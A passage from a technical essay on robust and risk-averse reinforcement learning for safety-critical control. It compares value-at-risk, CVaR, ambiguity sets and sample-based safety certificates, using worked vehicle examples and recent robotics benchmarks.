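The state can also leave out something important. Suppose a hidden brake fault causes all the crashes, so the vehicle crashes on both shortcuts in 3% of two-leg journeys and on neither in the rest. Each shortcut still has a 3% crash probability, and the expected return is still 134. But a planner who treats the legs as independent computes a VaR of −900 at the 1% level, when the true value is −2000. The proof of the robust floor also fails, because after one crash the probability of another is 100%, far outside any reasonable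 set, though the mean happens to be right for this plan. The problem is fairly easy to spot because the crashes cluster. If the legs were independent, two or more double crashes in a hundred journeys would happen only about 0.4% of the time.

Designers can't detect a wrong reward from transition data. In these examples, the designer chose the crash penalty of 1,000. With crash probabilities up to 3.5%, the robust planner takes the shortcut only if the penalty is below about 1,043, so a 5% increase from 1,000 reverses the choice. The quantile floor only requires defining which outcomes count as success, which is easier to agree on than the size of a penalty.

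The horizon matters for a similar reason. If a floor holds on 95% of journeys, the chance of falling below it at least once in 20 independent journeys can be as high as 64%. With discounting, the two floors on the mean can also miss late harm, as limits on expected cost did.

Some planners measure risk per step, which avoids having to choose a run. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to the reward at a single step, drawn at random with lower weight on later steps. For a vehicle that always takes the shortcut, this CVaR is −560 at the 5% level, however long the vehicle drives. CVaR of the total over 100 legs gave about 24 per leg. Both calculations use the same kernel and risk measure, so a regulator who reads only "CVaR at 5%" cannot tell whether it was applied to a single step or to the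 total.

### Three difficult cases

Training data can miss a hazard: if the shortcut has a 2% crash probability, a hundred test trips will produce no crash about 13% of the time. After a hundred trips without a crash, the quantile planner who uses the observed frequency sets the crash probability to zero and computes a floor of 100. A robust planner with a Kullback–Leibler ball around that estimate also computes 100. The percentile planner with a uniform prior allows crash probabilities up to about 2.9% at 95% confidence, which gives a floor of 68. An L1 ball based on Hoeffding's inequality allows up to 14.8%, which gives a floor of −63.

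The last two planners do better only because their models list a crash as a possible outcome. If nobody thought of flooding, no prior or ball over the listed states will include it. A designer can add a catch-all state with a very low reward for anything unexplained, but must then decide how likely that state is.

Suppose the shortcut's crash probability starts at 3% and brake wear raises it by 0.1 percentage points each month. An ambiguity set that extends to 3.5% contains the true probability for five months. The quantile floor at the 5% level stays at 100 for 20 months, then drops to −1000.

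The percentile planner has a subtler problem. If the vehicle makes 100 trips a month and the planner pools 20 months of records, they will contain about 79 crashes in 2,000 trips. The 95% upper bound on the crash probability is then about 4.7%, although the current probability is already 5%. The old data tighten the bound around an outdated crash rate. Monthly counts would be more up to date but very noisy, because even unworn brakes would produce five or more crashes in nearly one month in five. Adding the age of the brakes to the state is probably better. That makes the kernel stable again but leaves fewer observations for each age.

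Training a policy under changing dynamics does not necessarily make it robust to them. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested OMPO, a method designed for shifting dynamics, in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark with more than 60 simulated tasks. They varied gravity and wind for a four-legged robot, and torso and foot length for a hopping robot. In both tasks, OMPO did much worse than under stable conditions, even though the changes were already present during training.

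Suppose a rival can shift the 6% crash risk between the mountain road and the coast road in response to the planner's choices. Before deployment, the rival splits the risk evenly, so the records show 3% on each road. A planner using value-at-risk (VaR) at the 5% level computes a return floor of 100 for either road, and might always take the mountain road. The rival then moves all the risk there, which lowers the VaR to −1000 and the expected return to 34.

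More records from before deployment make the percentile planner's guarantee more misleading. After 300 crashes in 10,000 trips, it is 95% confident of an expected return of at least about 64, but the rival's response lowers that return to 34. The robust planner who tosses a coin to choose between the roads still gets 67, provided that the rival can't see the coin. This case suits the robust approach best because the approach's proof already assumes an opponent, but the uncertainty set must describe everything the opponent can do.

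An opponent who tampers with sensors changes the states the controller observes, not the transition kernel. Gu and colleagues gave a language model a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and let it feed false states to a walking robot trained with PPO. The robot lost more reward than it did under random noise of the same size, and attacks every 100 steps reduced its reward more than attacks every 500. Testing against random faults can therefore understate the damage an adaptive opponent can do.

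### How much evidence a rare failure needs

If n independent trials produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. To certify a failure probability of one in a thousand, an operator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if one fails. Certifying one in a million requires three million trials without a failure.

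A system has to be much better than the standard to pass reliably. If its true failure probability is one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it will complete 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true failure probability must be about one in 28,000.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand trips in one dry week reveal little about safety on ice, and simulator runs only establish how safe the controller is in the simulator. A new version of the controller needs new trials, unless the designer can show that the change doesn't matter.

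Estimating how often failures occur is easier than estimating how bad they are. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) estimated the CVaR of a heavy-tailed cost from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples. The estimate improved with sample size, but they warn that extra samples may not make the estimated distribution much more accurate.

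An ambiguity set's radius is harder to justify than a failure count. The planner can derive the part of the radius that allows for estimation error from data, but this takes far more observations, because the set has to contain the true transition probabilities at every state-action pair. Suppose each of 250 state-action pairs has one dangerous transition, and the planner wants to show with 95% confidence overall that all 250 probabilities are below one in a thousand. By the union bound, each pair needs about 8,500 observations without a dangerous transition, or 2.1 million altogether. Those observations can support a floor for any policy, whereas the 3,000 trips can be used to certify only the policy followed on them.

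The rest of the radius has to cover the difference between the test environment and the real one, which no amount of test data can measure. Distance may also be a poor measure of danger. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust learning methods, tested a robot policy that uses camera images to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but cut the policy's performance to a third of its normal level. A change in brightness altered the images seven times as much but barely reduced performance. A ball large enough to contain the harmful blur would therefore also contain many harmless changes.

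### Sampling disturbances instead of choosing a radius

In November 2026, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, published a method that needs no radius around a nominal distribution. It applies to a system whose next state is a known function of the current state and a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The disturbances must be independent and come from one fixed distribution. The engineer doesn't know the distribution but does know the range of possible disturbances. The method then works as follows:

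1. Find a core region inside the safe region that the system can never leave, whatever disturbance in the range occurs. This is a worst-case calculation and needs no probabilities.
2. Draw M disturbances, and find a score for each state that is zero or negative outside the safe region. For every sampled disturbance, one step from any safe state outside the core must multiply the score by at least a fixed factor above 1.
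3. Certify the states whose score is above a chosen positive threshold.

The score of a safe state outside the core has an upper limit, so it can grow only a limited number of times before the system reaches the core. Call that number K. If M is at least

(2/ε) · [ log(1/δ) + m ],

where m is the number of unknown coefficients, then with confidence 1 − δ each step raises the score as required with probability at least 1 − ε. The system therefore reaches the core, and stays safe for ever, with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. With ε = 3%, δ = 0.1% and 16 unknowns, this takes 1,528 samples.

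Wu and colleagues tested it on nine systems. In the first, the core filled 10% of the safe region, and a purely worst-case version of step 2 couldn't enlarge it. Sampling enlarged the certified region to 86% on average, though only 43% had a guaranteed safety probability of at least 80%. For a six-dimensional system, the core filled 6.5%, and the region with an 80% guarantee filled 19%.

An 80% chance of staying safe is far too low for most vehicles. Raising it to 99.9% with K = 5 and the same 16 unknowns would take about 229,000 samples, so ruling out rare failures still takes a lot of data. But each sample is a measured gust rather than a trip, and can be collected without crashing a vehicle.

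The method is weak in all three difficult cases. A gust outside the assumed range can invalidate both the core and the score, wear changes the function that the engineer treated as known, and an adaptive opponent produces disturbances that aren't independent. The certificate covers only a system with a fixed controller, so engineers can use it to check a policy but not to choose one. Sampling replaces a set of probability distributions with a set of possible disturbances, and the set of disturbances is usually easier to defend on physical grounds.

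Wu and colleagues also prove that if the safe region contains no such core, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state. A designer who wants safety over an unlimited horizon therefore still needs the worst-case calculation.

### Whether robots should use value-at-risk

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue from axioms that robots shouldn't use VaR. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires a deposit to cover the costs of operation, all expressed in money. The risk measure sets the size of the deposit. They propose six axioms for it: the four axioms of coherence, law-invariance, and a rule that when two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both is the sum of their separate deposits. The only measures that satisfy all six are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, with the mean and the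 worst case as extremes.

VaR fails only one axiom, that the risk of two costs combined is never greater than the sum of their separate risks, as the example of the two independent shortcuts showed. Majumdar and Pavone's example shows that VaR also ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold. Two controllers face three outcomes with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The first controller's costs are 1, 2 and 3, and the second's are 1, 1.99 and ten billion. At the 30% level, the first has a VaR of 2 and the second 1.99, so a robot that minimises VaR picks the second, while one that minimises CVaR picks the first. Majumdar and Pavone also note that the Basel Committee changed its banking guidelines in 2014 to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk.

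The main reply is that operators and regulators often state their requirements as failure probabilities. If the rule is at most one collision in a thousand trips, a chance constraint with α = 0.001 expresses it exactly. Majumdar and Pavone accept that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions, but object to using them where the size of the loss varies.

VaR's failure to satisfy subadditivity also matters less when the requirement is a failure probability. The chance that at least one of two robots fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, so a regulator can divide a total allowance between them. The trouble with VaR arises from using the same 5% level for each robot and for the pair. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether this axiom applies to low-level control. A humanoid robot can't separate keeping its torso upright from keeping its gaze steady,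 so it is unclear what diversifying between the two tasks would mean.

Their advice for decisions over time is also hard to reconcile with the axioms. They recommend applying a one-step measure again at every step, so that later assessments never contradict earlier ones. But as with step-by-step CVaR, the resulting score for the total cost violates law invariance, one of the six requirements. They acknowledge that such nested scores are difficult to interpret.

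The axioms make a good case against using VaR as the only objective when losses vary in size, but they don't show that a regulator is wrong to limit the probability of a collision. A sensible specification could limit that probability and minimize the CVaR or mean of the remaining losses. The designer would still have to put a monetary value on the damage, and many people would reject the premise that a deposit of money can compensate for a death.

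### Experiments under shifted dynamics

A direct test would train a robust policy and a quantile policy on the same task, change the dynamics, and compare the means and low quantiles of their returns. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The closest experiments use CVaR instead of VaR, or compare robust methods only with ordinary learning.

*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2025) comes closest. In one task, a shop holds up to ten units of stock and faces random demand. The table gives the best policies under several criteria, with CVaR applied at every step.

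| Criterion | Reorders when stock is at or below | Fills stock up to |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2 | 8 |
| CVaR at 50% | 4 | 8 |
| CVaR at 20% | 5 | 8 |
| Robust, Kullback–Leibler ball | 4 | 7 |
| Robust, Wasserstein ball | 3 | 8, or 7 from a stock of 2 |

Risk aversion made the shop reorder sooner but left the target at 8, whereas the robust policies also changed the target. Step-by-step CVaR is a robust criterion with a particular ambiguity set, so the difference comes from the shapes of the sets.

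Han and colleagues then trained policies on a betting game with ten coins and a 60% chance of heads, and tested them with chances from 50% to 70%, from 40% to 80%, and from 30% to 90%. They averaged 50 runs and scored each policy by its worst result in the range. Under small shifts, the policy that was best in training usually remained best, and under the largest shifts all the methods did about equally well. The robust methods had an advantage only when the real shift matched the radius used in training.

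Han and colleagues compared the robust methods with their own hybrid on expected cost, but compared a CVaR method with the hybrid on CVaR, so these tests do not rank robustness against risk aversion. The hybrid, which applies one risk measure to chance variation and another to uncertainty about the kernel, did well in both comparisons.

Extra caution about the model increased losses on market data when Han and colleagues hedged one option on each of two Chinese share indices for a year. The version that used CVaR over possible models lost 401 and 190 yuan, compared with 96 and 99 for the version that used the mean and 455 and 253 for the standard Black–Scholes hedge. With only two price histories, the ranking could easily be luck.

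The large benchmarks test robust methods but not policies that maximise a quantile of the return. Gu and colleagues mention CVaR only as a possible way to score results. Chen and colleagues ran 14 robust and six standard algorithms through 220 disturbances, with five training runs each and 20 test episodes per condition. On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference returns, the robust algorithms outscored the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest of four shift levels and by 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups got much worse as the shifts grew. Methods did not reliably do best on the kind of shift they were designed for.

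Chen and colleagues also found that a method can score well on performance and still behave unsafely. Two methods both scored 99.6% on a drawer-opening task, but SPiDR-PPO, which adds a penalty when its models' estimates of safety differ, kept within the joint-strain limit in 84% of episodes, while the other method never did. Both had trained with randomised physics, so the test conditions were not entirely new to them.

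Risk-averse policies have also performed well under some shifts. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) compares five CVaR policies for a four-legged robot with one trained by PPO, in eight environments that differ from the training environment. With drifting sensor noise or a 0.05-second delay in the joint commands, the most risk-averse policy, at the 5% level, had nearly twice the average return and CVaR of PPO. Greater risk aversion also helped on rough ground and against random pushes, but it involved a trade-off in the other four environments.

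In *DiffCVaR* (2026), a robot moves among obstacles under a CVaR safety constraint. Letting it adjust its risk level for each obstacle raised the success rate from 92% to 97% and cut collisions from 7.6% to 2.6%. In unfamiliar conditions, ordinary reinforcement learning often did worse than planners that solved an optimisation problem with a CVaR constraint at each step. A collision rate of 2.6% is still 26 times the limit of one in a thousand, which would take 3,000 collision-free trials to certify.
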